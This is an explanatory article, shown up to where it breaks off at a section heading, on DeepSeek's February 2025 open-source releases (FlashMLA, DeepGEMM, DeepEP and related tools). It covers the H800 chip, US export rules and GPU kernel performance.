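# DeepSeek's Open Source Week: the GPU kernels and cluster software released in February 2025

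## The H800 chip and DeepSeek's software before February 2025

Open Source Week was a series of software releases by DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, from 24 to 28 February 2025. The company published low-level code behind two of its language models. DeepSeek-V3 was a general model released in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model built on V3 and released a month later. The code included programs for graphics processors (GPUs), libraries for moving data between GPUs, and a file system. On 1 March, DeepSeek also described how it served the two models and what this cost. It had written most of the software for the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The H800 is weaker than Nvidia's standard H100 in two respects and otherwise equal to it. Some of the released software therefore compensates for the H800's weaknesses, while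 other parts are just as useful on H100s.

### The export rules and what they removed

In October 2022 the US government began to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), required exporters to get a license for any chip that met two conditions. First, the chip's links to other chips, excluding memory chips, had a total bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. Second, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that figure with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau reviewed most license applications with a presumption of denial.

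The H100, the main chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, exceeded both limits. Nvidia's datasheet lists 900 GB/s for NVLink, the link between GPUs in one server, and 1,979 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format. The BF16 figure assumes matrices with many zeros that the chip can skip. The rule counted ordinary dense matrices, for which the H100 is half as fast, at about 989 TFLOPS. Multiplied by 16 bits, this gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. To get under the arithmetic limit, Nvidia would have had to give up more than two-thirds of the chip's speed. Slowing the links was a much smaller sacrifice, and it was enough because the rule applied only to chips that reached both limits. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia released two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, with transfer rates below 600 GB/s. Nvidia confirmed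 in Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* that the H800 was an export version of the H100 and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes two differences between the H800 and the H100. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900, and its arithmetic on 64-bit numbers (FP64) is slower. The PCIe bus, which connects a GPU to the rest of the server, adds 128 GB/s on the H100. If the H800 has the same bus, its links total 528 GB/s, a little under the export limit. Scientific simulations need FP64, but language models run on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so only the slower NVLink mattered to DeepSeek.

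The rest of the chip was unchanged. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026), a survey of 102 GPU models, describes the silicon in the A800 and H800 as "basically identical" to that in the unrestricted versions. The table compares the two chips as SXM modules, the form DeepSeek uses. Tensor Cores are the chip's units for matrix multiplication, and FP8 is an 8-bit number format.

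| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, both directions | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| FP64 arithmetic | 34 TFLOPS (67 on Tensor Cores) | reduced |
| BF16 on Tensor Cores, dense | about 989 TFLOPS | same |
| FP8 on Tensor Cores, dense | about 1,979 TFLOPS | same |
| Main memory | 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s | same |

The H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100. Nvidia had no reason to slow the memory, since the export rule did not count memory bandwidth. DeepSeek (2025) reports a program that reads memory at 3,000 GB/s on an H800, about 90% of the H100's rated speed. Commentators have sometimes got this wrong. *DeepSeek's Hardware Innovations*, a newsletter article from Nexan Insights, links DeepSeek's low-level programming to the H800's "specific memory bandwidth limitations".

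A year later the bureau announced new rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). They dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, so Nvidia could no longer avoid the controls by reducing it. The arithmetic threshold of 4,800 now applied on its own, and a second test, based on performance per square millimeter of chip, covered some slower chips. The H800 scored about 15,800, and DigiTimes listed it among the chips affected. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, attributes the change to the bureau's belief that chips like the H800 offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule had an effective date of 16 November 2023, so Chinese companies could buy H800s without a license for thirteen months at most, though they could keep using the ones they had.

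### A DeepSeek server and the GPUs in it

A DeepSeek server, or node, holds eight H800s. NVLink's 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, so a GPU can send at most 200 GB/s to the other GPUs in the node while receiving as much. Zhao and colleagues give the achievable rate as about 160 GB/s. Traffic between nodes goes over InfiniBand, a network for computing clusters. Each GPU has its own 400-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand card. That speed equals 50 GB/s, but small messages and delays reduce it to about 40 GB/s in practice. The cards use RDMA, which transfers data directly between the memories of two machines without their processors copying it. A ninth card connects the node to a separate storage network.

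Data therefore move about four times as fast within a node, over NVLink, as between nodes, over InfiniBand. With H100s the nominal ratio would be nine to one. The export rule narrowed the gap by slowing NVLink and left InfiniBand unchanged. Zhao and colleagues present the node's eight InfiniBand cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's H100 servers also have eight.

The GPU does its computing in streaming multiprocessors (SMs), independent processing blocks with their own arithmetic units and fast memory. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that each SM in the H800 has 128 CUDA cores for general arithmetic, four Tensor Cores, and 256 KB of fast memory that serves partly as a cache and partly as working space for the programmer. That study used the plug-in card version, which has 114 SMs. The core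 counts in Del Sozzo and colleagues imply 132 for the SXM module. The registers sit closest to the arithmetic units and hold the numbers a program is working on at that moment. They are the chip's fastest and scarcest storage, and a program that needs too many of them slows down.

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU and does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Whether memory or arithmetic limits its speed depends on how much arithmetic it does for each byte it reads. An H800 can perform about 295 BF16 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory (989 TFLOPS divided by 3.35 TB/s). A kernel that does much less arithmetic per byte is memory-bound, meaning the Tensor Cores sit idle until data arrives, while one that does much more is compute-bound. The H100 has the same ratio, so a technique that eases either limit addresses the Hopper design and would be useful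 even without the export rules.

### The models: experts and a compressed cache

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word). An MoE model replaces one large block in a layer with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. V3 has 256 routed experts in each MoE layer and uses 8 of them for each token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for LLaMA-3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with fewer parameters.

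The MoE design reduces arithmetic but adds communication between GPUs. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up about 671 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H800s. DeepSeek therefore places different experts on different GPUs across several nodes, an arrangement called expert parallelism. In every MoE layer, GPUs send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts, a step called dispatch. Those GPUs then send back the results, which the receiving GPU adds up in the combine step.

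Zhao and colleagues calculate what this traffic costs when the model writes text. They assume that each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. A token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which goes out to nine experts at one byte per number and comes back at two. Over one InfiniBand card the transfers take

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

DeepSeek processes two batches at once, so that one can compute while the other communicates. This doubles the time per layer, and V3's 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. This speed is an upper limit because the calculation leaves out every other delay. With links of 900 GB/s, as in Nvidia's later GB200 racks, the same formula gives about 1,200 tokens per second, though the engineers had not tested this. InfiniBand is the bottleneck in this example, and an H100 cluster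 with the same network cards would have the same bottleneck.

Attention, the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones, has a different bottleneck. For every earlier token, it uses two sets of vectors, called keys and values, which the model stores in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Serving a model has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the Tensor Cores busy. In decode, it generates one token at a time and must reread the entire cache for each one. Decode is therefore usually memory-bound, and the size of the cache largely determines its speed and how many users a GPU can serve at once.

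DeepSeek's answer is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it had already used in V3's predecessor. Standard attention has many "heads" that work in parallel, with keys and values of their own or in small groups that share them. MLA stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, from which all the heads draw. In V3 that vector has 576 numbers of two bytes each, and over 61 layers this comes to 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB per token. LLaMA-3.1 405B stores keys and values for 8 groups of heads, with 128 numbers in each vector, over 126 layers:

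2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 126 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 KB.

For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 GB compared with 52 GB. MLA reduces memory use and memory traffic, and the H800 matches the H100 in both memory capacity and bandwidth.

### The V3 report and the claim about CUDA

DeepSeek published V3's weights in December 2024 and explained much of the software behind the model in the technical report. The report described DualPipe, a training schedule that overlaps communication with computation; DeepSeek's kernels for dispatch and combine between nodes; a method for training in FP8 that corrects for the low precision of Hopper's Tensor Cores; and the practice of keeping extra copies of busy experts when serving the model. DeepSeek did not release the code for these, so outside engineers who wanted to use them had to write their own.

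DeepSeek mentioned in the report that its communication kernels used "customized PTX" instructions. PTX is part of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so press reports in early 2025 were wrong to claim that the company had "bypassed CUDA". A programmer normally writes a kernel in CUDA's version of C++. Nvidia's compiler translates the kernel into PTX, an assembly-like language that Nvidia designed and documents, and then into SASS, the machine code for a particular generation of chips. Programmers can also write lines of PTX by hand inside a CUDA kernel when they want an instruction that the compiler would not choose. DeepSeek did this so that its communication kernels would use less of the GPU's cache and interfere less with the SMs that were busy computing. Kernels with handwritten PTX are still CUDA programs and are, if anything, harder to move to another manufacturer's chips than ordinary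 CUDA code.

PTX gives programmers less control over the hardware than some accounts suggest. PTX code refers to virtual registers, and Nvidia's assembler assigns the real ones when it produces SASS. Nexan Insights correctly places PTX below CUDA C++ in Nvidia's own tools, but overstates its power by crediting it with "near-total control" over how instructions map to registers and SMs. DeepSeek also took a more unusual step, which became known only when it released DeepEP. That code uses a PTX load instruction in a way whose behavior Nvidia does not guarantee.

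### The announcement and the timetable

On 21 February 2025, TechNode reported, DeepSeek announced on X that it would publish five code repositories over the following week, one a day. It called them "humble building blocks of our online service" and stressed that it already ran them in production. Xinhua (2025), in *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem*, also counted five, and reported that one of them, FlashMLA, received over 5,000 GitHub stars (bookmarks) within six hours. DeepSeek's index of the week links to eight repositories, because it released several on both the fourth and fifth days.

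| Date (2025) | Release | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | FlashMLA | Kernel for MLA in the decode stage on Hopper GPUs |
| 25 February | DeepEP | Communication library for dispatch and combine |
| 26 February | DeepGEMM | Library for matrix multiplication (GEMM) in FP8 |
| 27 February | DualPipe | Training schedule that overlaps computation and communication |
| 27 February | EPLB | Load balancer that spreads experts over GPUs |
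| 27 February | Profiling data | Recordings of how computation and communication overlap in V3 and R1 |
| 28 February | 3FS | Parallel file system for solid-state drives and RDMA networks |
| 28 February | smallpond | Data-processing framework that runs on 3FS |
| 1 March | Inference system overview | Document on the serving of V3 and R1, with throughput and cost figures |

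## FlashMLA and DeepGEMM: the attention and matrix-multiplication kernels

DeepSeek released FlashMLA on 24 February 2025 and DeepGEMM two days later. FlashMLA computes attention while a model generates text, and DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. Each ran on a single GPU at release and works around features that the H800 shares with the H100.

### Why arithmetic limits MLA decoding

Decode is usually memory-bound, but MLA can be an exception. DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel*, a document of 22 April 2025, derives this by counting operations and bytes. Suppose a GPU holds *h* attention heads, processes *q* new tokens per request, and has *s* earlier tokens in its cache. Each head compares each new token with all *s* cached vectors, using the 576 numbers in each vector. It then adds up the same vectors with different weights, this time using only 512 of the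 numbers. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, this takes

2 × h × q × s × (576 + 512) operations.

All the heads share one cached vector per token, at two bytes per number, so the GPU reads only

2 × 576 × s bytes.

The ratio is 1.89hq, or roughly 2hq, operations per byte. When every head has its own keys and values, the ratio is about 1.

An H800 can nominally perform 295 operations per byte read. Under heavy load it slows its clock, in DeepSeek's case to about 1,600 MHz, which lowers its peak from 990 to about 865 TFLOPS. With a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, that works out to 258 operations per byte. By the rounded formula, a kernel reaches this ratio when heads times new tokens equals about 128. V3 has 128 heads, and DeepSeek keeps all of them on each GPU during decoding, so it treats the kernel as compute-bound. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published two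 months before the release, described splitting the heads over four GPUs, which would leave 32 on each and make the kernel clearly memory-bound.

With one new token per request, MLA is closer to the boundary between memory-bound and compute-bound than DeepSeek's rounding suggests. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on a competing kernel, gives the unrounded ratio for 128 heads as about 242 operations per byte, slightly below the threshold of 258. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) uses a ratio of 256 and the nominal threshold of 295, and also places MLA just short of being compute-bound. But no kernel reaches peak arithmetic speed or peak memory bandwidth. At the best speeds DeepSeek reports for FlashMLA, 660 TFLOPS and 3,000 GB/s, the threshold is 220, so at a ratio of 242 arithmetic is the bottleneck in practice, by a small margin. With two new tokens,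 the ratio doubles to 484 and arithmetic is clearly the bottleneck. This happens in speculative decoding, where a model drafts several tokens with little computation and then checks them together.

### The register problem and the seesaw schedule

A compute-bound kernel has to keep the Tensor Cores busy to run fast. Attention makes this difficult because it alternates between two types of unit. The Tensor Cores multiply queries by cached vectors to produce scores. The CUDA cores then turn the scores into weights with the softmax function, which takes an exponential of every score. Finally, the Tensor Cores multiply the weights by the values. FlashAttention, the widely used algorithm that FlashMLA builds on, goes through the cache block by block and keeps a running output. It subtracts the largest score so far before taking exponentials to avoid overflow. When a block contains a new maximum,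 the kernel has to rescale the output accumulated so far.

On Hopper, FlashAttention-3 uses two warpgroups (groups of 128 threads), each with its own output. While one warpgroup computes its softmax on the CUDA cores, the other uses the Tensor Cores, and then they swap. MLA's outputs are too large for this. FlashMLA processes 64 rows at a time, where a row is one head's work for one new token, and each row produces 512 numbers, so one output needs 64 × 512 = 32,768 registers. Hopper's matrix instruction requires the output to stay in registers, and an SM has 65,536 of them, so two outputs would leave none for anything else.

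DeepSeek's first version already divided one output between two warpgroups, as sword865, in *FlashMLA Kernel Analysis*, found from reading the code. One warpgroup computed all the scores while the other mainly loaded data, and each then multiplied the weights by its half of the values. The April version has both warpgroups compute scores, for two blocks of the cache at once. Warpgroup 0 holds the left 256 columns of the output and warpgroup 1 the right 256. They proceed as follows:

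1. Warpgroup 0 computes the scores for block 0, and warpgroup 1 those for block 1.
2. Warpgroup 0 updates the maximum and turns its scores into weights. It rescales the left half of the output by a factor *a*, equal to exp(old maximum − new maximum), and adds block 0's contribution.
3. Warpgroup 1 updates the maximum again, which gives a second factor *b*, and computes the weights for block 1. It rescales the right half by *a* × *b* and adds block 1's contribution.
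4. Warpgroup 0 multiplies its weights by *b*, to bring them into line with the latest maximum. Warpgroup 1 uses them to add block 0's contribution to the right half.
5. Warpgroup 0 rescales the left half by *b* and adds block 1's contribution, using warpgroup 1's weights.

Both halves now include both blocks, and the result is mathematically the same as FlashAttention's. (DeepSeek's document mistakenly reverses the subtraction in the exponent.) One warpgroup can compute a softmax while the other multiplies matrices, although the SM holds only one output. DeepSeek calls this "seesaw" scheduling. The new kernel also loads each block of 64 cached vectors in nine pieces and starts multiplying when the first piece arrives.

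### FlashMLA's speed

The *FlashMLA* README (Li, 2025) reports up to 580 TFLOPS on compute-bound work and 3,000 GB/s on memory-bound work. The seesaw version raised compute-bound performance to 660 TFLOPS, and DeepSeek accepted that it was about 2% slower than the old version on memory-bound work.

| Version | Highest speed | Share of nominal peak (990 TFLOPS) | Share of throttled peak (865 TFLOPS) |
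|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 580 TFLOPS | 59% | 67% |
| April 2025 | 660 TFLOPS | 67% | 76% |

Some press reports misread the first version's figures. Wccftech's *China Doesn’t Need “Cutting-Edge” Accelerators To Progress With AI* (2025) described 580 TFLOPS as about eight times the industry's standard rating, and 3,000 GB/s as almost twice the H800's theoretical peak. The H800's correct peaks are 990 TFLOPS and 3,350 GB/s, which no software can exceed. The eightfold claim matches a social media post, reproduced by ITC.ua (2025), that compared 580 TFLOPS with an unexplained "industry avg" of 73.5 TFLOPS. The same post put the H800's memory bandwidth at 1,681 GB/s, about half the true figure.

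Outside engineers soon found workloads on which FlashMLA ran well below its best speed. In March 2025, Spector, Singhal and colleagues at Stanford tested it in *ThunderMLA* on an H100 with four prompts ranging from 1,696 to 45,118 tokens. They assumed that eight GPUs shared the attention heads, with 16 on each, and that the model processed four new tokens at once. FlashMLA took 52 microseconds and their own kernel took 41. FlashMLA divides long prompts among the SMs, then launches a second kernel to combine the partial results. Launching a kernel can take several microseconds, and some SMs sit idle while the last ones finish. ThunderMLA does both jobs in one kernel, in which each SM follows a schedule prepared in advance.

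The gap depended on the workload. With 132 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each, ThunderMLA was only 7.6% faster, and FlashMLA was reading memory at 2,839 GB/s, about 85% of the peak. Preparing ThunderMLA's schedule also took 1 to 2 milliseconds, while saving 11 microseconds in each of V3's 61 layers saves only about 0.7 milliseconds per pass through the model. The method still saves time because the CPU can prepare schedules while the GPU is working, and one schedule can be used for several passes. The Stanford group tested only the first version of FlashMLA, and only on memory-bound work (16 heads times four tokens is 64, half the threshold), so the results are little guide to the compute-bound case for which DeepSeek wrote the seesaw version. That version also overlaps the two kernels, which should remove some of the delay that ThunderMLA avoids.

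A small number of heads can also waste arithmetic. With 16 heads and one new token, only 16 of FlashMLA's 64 rows contain real work, and the rest are padding. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) reduces this padding by swapping the rows and columns of the calculation, and reports a speed 2.78 times that of FlashMLA on an H20 with 64,000 tokens in the cache. The H20 is a Hopper chip with only 148 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so wasted operations slow it down a lot. On faster chips they may add almost no time. LMSYS, the group behind the serving software SGLang, deliberately pads the heads for FlashMLA and calls the overhead negligible in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), because memory is usually the bottleneck there.

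Zadouri and colleagues at Princeton called FlashMLA the most optimized MLA code they could find. Their own kernel was about 20% faster with one new token and more than twice as fast with two. It computes a different form of attention, which splits the compressed vector in two and does about half as much arithmetic per byte, so a developer would have to train a model with that design to benefit. They tested a version of FlashMLA from 28 March, which predates the seesaw schedule.

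### DeepGEMM and Hopper's truncated sums

DeepGEMM multiplies matrices in FP8, a number format that doubles the Tensor Cores' speed compared with BF16 but can represent only a narrow range of values. Matrices are usually scaled so that their largest entry fits the format. With one scaling factor for the whole matrix, a single outlier pushes all the other entries toward the bottom of the range, where they lose precision or become zero. DeepSeek uses a separate factor for each group of 128 consecutive activations (the numbers passing through the model) from one token and for each 128 × 128 block of weights, so an outlier affects only its own group or block.

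Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and in DeepSeek's method the scaling factors change every 128 terms along that sum. Hopper's Tensor Cores cannot apply these factors while computing the sum.

They also add FP8 products imprecisely. DeepSeek's engineers describe the process in the V3 report, and Zhao and colleagues give more detail in their later hardware paper. A Tensor Core takes 32 products at a time and shifts them to align their binary points with that of the largest. It keeps 13 binary digits after the point and cuts off the rest. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) independently confirmed the 13 digits in tests on H100 and H200 chips. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) notes that Nvidia's instruction manual specifies only a precision between 16-bit and 32-bit for these sums.

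A small example shows the effect. Suppose a sum has 4,096 terms, of which the first is 1 and the others are all 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00006. The exact result is

1 + 4,095 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.2499.

When the running total is 1, a Tensor Core can't add anything smaller than 2⁻¹³, so it cuts each small term to zero and returns 1, an error of 20%. Real data are less extreme. When DeepSeek multiplied random matrices, summing 4,096 terms for each entry of the result, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

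DeepGEMM stops the Tensor Cores after every 128 terms and moves the partial sum to the CUDA cores, which add the partial sums in full 32-bit precision. In the example, the first group still gives 1, because its 127 small terms disappear. The other 31 groups contain only small terms, which the Tensor Cores can add correctly, and each gives 128 ÷ 16,384 = 0.0078. The CUDA cores obtain

1 + 31 × 0.0078125 ≈ 1.2422,

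an error of 0.6%. They also multiply each partial sum by its scaling factors at this point, so one step solves both problems. To limit the delay, one warpgroup moves its partial sums while another keeps the Tensor Cores working.

DeepSeek took the idea of moving sums to the CUDA cores from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library for writing such kernels. In test runs on two smaller models, the whole FP8 method kept the training loss within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. DeepSeek still called moving the sums "merely a compromise" and asked chip makers for more precise sums and built-in scaling, both of which Blackwell has. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, the B200 keeps 25 digits after the point, so it would compute the example correctly without moving sums to the CUDA cores.

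### An edit to the machine code

DeepGEMM's most unusual technique worked below PTX, at the level of machine code (SASS). DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* README of February 2025 reports that CUTLASS's FP8 kernel ran faster when compiled with version 12.3 of the compiler than with 12.2. DeepSeek's engineers compared the machine code and found that the newer compiler had flipped one bit in an alternating pattern across a series of addition instructions. They identified it as the "yield" bit with the help of open-source tools that outsiders had written for Nvidia's machine code. The bit seems to let an SM switch to another warp, a group of 32 threads that run together, though DeepSeek called this explanation "just a guess".

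DeepSeek then wrote a script that made a similar change to DeepGEMM after compilation, editing the multiply-add instructions that the CUDA cores use to scale and add the partial sums. The script also flipped a "reuse" bit, because register values may not be ready for reuse after a warp yields. The change gave the SMs more opportunities to run these instructions while the Tensor Cores were multiplying, and made some multiplications at least 10% faster.

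Some engineers who discussed the release online found this astonishing. Others replied that programmers had edited Nvidia's machine code for years, and one recalled that a team of three at a former employer had decoded most of the instructions of Volta, an older Nvidia generation, to speed up matrix multiplication. DeepSeek removed the script on 20 July 2025 because version 12.9 of Nvidia's compiler arranged the instructions this way automatically.

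### DeepGEMM's speed

The README lists speedups of 1.0 to 2.7 times on an H800 for the matrix sizes in V3 and R1, compared with DeepSeek's own earlier code, which was built on CUTLASS 3.6. The figures therefore do not measure an advantage over other companies' software. The speedups were largest when there were few tokens to process, as in decoding.

| Type of multiplication | Speedup | TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
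| Ordinary, 64 tokens | 1.4 to 2.7 times | 206 to 336 |
| Ordinary, 128 tokens | 1.4 to 2.4 times | 352 to 645 |
| Ordinary, 4,096 tokens | 1.0 to 1.2 times | 590 to 1,358 |
| Grouped, for MoE experts | 1.1 to 1.2 times | 815 to 1,297 |

With 64 tokens, the GPU performs at most 128 operations for each one-byte weight it reads. FP8 arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 590 operations per weight, so these multiplications are memory-bound, which explains the low TFLOPS. DeepGEMM gains speed on small matrices partly by compiling each kernel when a program first needs it, with the exact sizes built in. It also divides matrices into blocks of unusual widths to use more of the chip's 132 SMs. For a 256 × 7,168 output, 128 × 128 blocks would occupy only 112 SMs, while 128 × 112 blocks occupy 128.

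By 18 April 2025, DeepSeek had raised DeepGEMM's top speed from about 1,350 to 1,550 TFLOPS, or from 69% to 78% of the nominal FP8 peak. Several engineers had asked how DeepGEMM compared with cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, and one measured cuBLAS at about 1,350 TFLOPS on an H200, almost exactly DeepGEMM's original top speed. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by testing a new kernel against both libraries. On an H100 NVL, the new kernel is on average 5.1% faster than DeepGEMM and 6.6% faster than the best cuBLAS setting. On a B200, it is 8.6% faster than DeepGEMM and 4.9% faster than cuBLAS. DeepGEMM thus appears to be slightly faster than Nvidia's library on Hopper and slightly slower on Blackwell. *TMA-Adaptive FP8 Grouped GEMM* (August 2025) used DeepGEMM as the state-of-the-art baseline on the H800.

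### Sparse attention and Mega MoE

DeepSeek extended both libraries to support its later models. In September 2025 the company released DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention. For each new token, a component called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the full attention calculation then covers only a limited number of them (2,048 in DeepSeek's benchmark). DeepSeek added kernels for the indexer's scoring to DeepGEMM and kernels for the sparse attention calculation to FlashMLA.

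DeepSeek also began to store most of the KV cache in FP8, which reduced it from 1,152 to 656 bytes per token in each layer. The sparse kernel multiplies in BF16, so it must first convert the FP8 values, and the H800 cannot do this directly. DeepSeek's *A Deep Dive Into The Flash MLA FP8 Decoding Kernel on Hopper* calculates that an SM with 64 heads needs about 50 clock cycles to convert one cached token but only 34 to multiply it. DeepSeek therefore pairs two SMs that work on different heads of the same token. Each converts half of the cached values and writes a copy into the other's fast memory, using a feature that Nvidia introduced with Hopper. The speed rose from 250 to 410 TFLOPS.

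On 16 April 2026, DeepSeek added Mega MoE to DeepGEMM, according to the 2026 version of the *DeepGEMM* README. Mega MoE runs the dispatch step, an expert's two matrix multiplications, the activation function between them and the combine step in a single kernel, which sends data over NVLink while the Tensor Cores compute. It needs a Blackwell GPU because it multiplies 8-bit activations by 4-bit weights, which Hopper's Tensor Cores do not support. LMSYS added it to SGLang that month to serve DeepSeek-V4.

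The original FlashMLA and DeepGEMM send nothing over NVLink, so neither compensates for the H800's slower links. The most closely related design choice is DeepSeek's decision to keep all 128 attention heads on each GPU, since dividing them would mean more traffic between GPUs. Zhao and colleagues cite the slow NVLink as a reason for not splitting layers this way during training. Another reason applies to decoding, on the H100 as much as the H800. With MLA, all the heads use the same compressed vectors, so each GPU would need its own copy of the cache if the heads were split.

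## DeepEP, DualPipe and EPLB: moving data between chips

In V3, 58 of the 61 layers are MoE layers, and each of these sends every token, about 7 KB of data, to eight experts that are mostly on other GPUs. The slowest part of the route is InfiniBand, which the export rule had not restricted. Three of DeepSeek's releases deal with this traffic. DeepEP moves the tokens, DualPipe schedules training so that the GPUs compute during the transfers, and EPLB spreads the work of busy experts over several GPUs.

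### Node-limited routing

DeepSeek had already designed the model to reduce this traffic. Zhao and colleagues explain the method with an example of eight nodes, each with eight GPUs, where each GPU holds four of the 256 experts. Let *t* be the time to send one token over InfiniBand. If a token's eight experts are on eight different nodes, sending it takes 8*t*. If several of them share a node, DeepSeek sends the token there only once, and the receiving GPU forwards it over NVLink to the other GPUs that need it. V3's router also restricts each token to four nodes, so the InfiniBand transfers take at most 4*t*. To choose the nodes, the router adds the two highest expert scores on each node and takes the four nodes with the highest sums. It then picks the eight experts from those nodes.

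For a batch of 4,096 tokens at 40 GB/s, this cuts the worst case for one dispatch from 5.9 to 2.9 milliseconds. The typical saving is smaller because eight experts picked at random would fall on about 5.3 of the eight nodes. Forwarding over NVLink alone would therefore reduce 8*t* to 5.3*t*, and the four-node limit reduces that by about a quarter.

Node-limited routing would suit H100s at least as well as H800s, though Zhao and colleagues present it as an adaptation to the H800. It relies on NVLink being faster than InfiniBand, and the gap is wider on the H100. DeepSeek calculated that an H800 node can pass each token to 3.2 experts on average before NVLink becomes the bottleneck. V3 needs an average of only two per node when it spreads a token's eight experts over four nodes, so even the H800's slower NVLink has spare capacity.

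### A token's path through DeepEP

DeepEP has separate kernels for high throughput and for low latency. DeepSeek uses the high-throughput kernels in training and prefill, where each GPU sends thousands of tokens at once. Suppose GPU 3 of node A holds a token that needs experts on GPUs 5 and 6 of node B. As Finn, in *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, explains, the token travels as follows:

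1. The GPUs exchange counts of the tokens they are about to send. Each can then reserve a buffer of the right size and work out where every sender's tokens belong in it.
2. GPU 3 of node A sends the token over InfiniBand to GPU 3 of node B. DeepEP always pairs GPUs with the same number, which limits how many connections each network card has to maintain.
3. GPU 3 of node B forwards the token over NVLink to GPUs 5 and 6, whose experts process it.
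4. The results return to GPU 3 of node B, which adds them up and sends only the sum over InfiniBand. GPU 3 of node A adds it to the results from other nodes.

SMs do the copying, forwarding and adding. During training, this work occupied up to 20 of the H800's 132 SMs (15%), leaving the Tensor Cores in those SMs idle.

In decode, each GPU sends far fewer tokens, and exchanging counts first would add a noticeable delay, so the low-latency kernels skip that step. Each GPU reserves a fixed region of memory for every pair of sender and local expert, so a sender can calculate the address itself and write to it immediately. It then writes the number of tokens, which also signals to the receiver that the data have arrived. Reserving fixed regions wastes memory. With 256 experts and up to 128 tokens per GPU, the dispatch buffer takes up 256 × 128 × 7,168 bytes = 235 MB, and on average about 3% of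 it contains tokens.

The low-latency kernels also bypass the CPU by using IBGDA, an Nvidia technique that lets the GPU write the transfer request and alert the network card itself. Normally, the GPU notifies a CPU thread, which does both. Once the GPU has alerted the card, all its SMs are free to compute for another batch while the card moves the data.

DeepSeek's *DeepEP* README gives these results for H800s in mid-2025, with 4,096 tokens per GPU for the high-throughput kernels and 128 for the low-latency ones:

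| GPUs | High-throughput dispatch | High-throughput combine | Low-latency dispatch | Low-latency combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one node) | 153 GB/s | 158 GB/s | 77 µs | 114 µs |
| 16 | 43 GB/s | 43 GB/s | 118 µs | 195 µs |
| 32 | 58 GB/s | 57 GB/s | 155 µs | 273 µs |
| 64 | 51 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 173 µs | 314 µs |
| 256 | not listed | not listed | 194 µs | 360 µs |

Within a node, DeepEP nearly reaches the 160 GB/s that NVLink achieves in practice on an H800. Some measured speeds between nodes exceed the network card's 50 GB/s, probably because they include tokens that never leave their node. DeepSeek says that its figures for a later version include such tokens. With 256 GPUs, low-latency dispatch and combine together take 554 microseconds. At a full 50 GB/s they would take 440, so DeepEP can't get much faster without faster links. These results partly reflect work by Tencent's network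 team, which made DeepEP up to 30% faster in April 2025.

DeepSeek chose DeepEP's default settings for its own cluster, and they worked poorly on faster links. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes tests on Nvidia's B200, whose NVLink is 4.5 times as fast as the H800's. Raising the number of SMs used for communication from 24 to 128 cut dispatch from 280 to 122 microseconds and combine from 334 to 127, but left few SMs for computing at the same time. Nous Research also concluded that its setup used 57% of the available NVLink bandwidth, compared with 34% for DeepSeek's. That comparison is wrong because it uses the H100's speed of 450 GB/s for the H800. DeepEP's 153 GB/s is 77% of the H800's actual 200 GB/s.

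### The undefined load instruction

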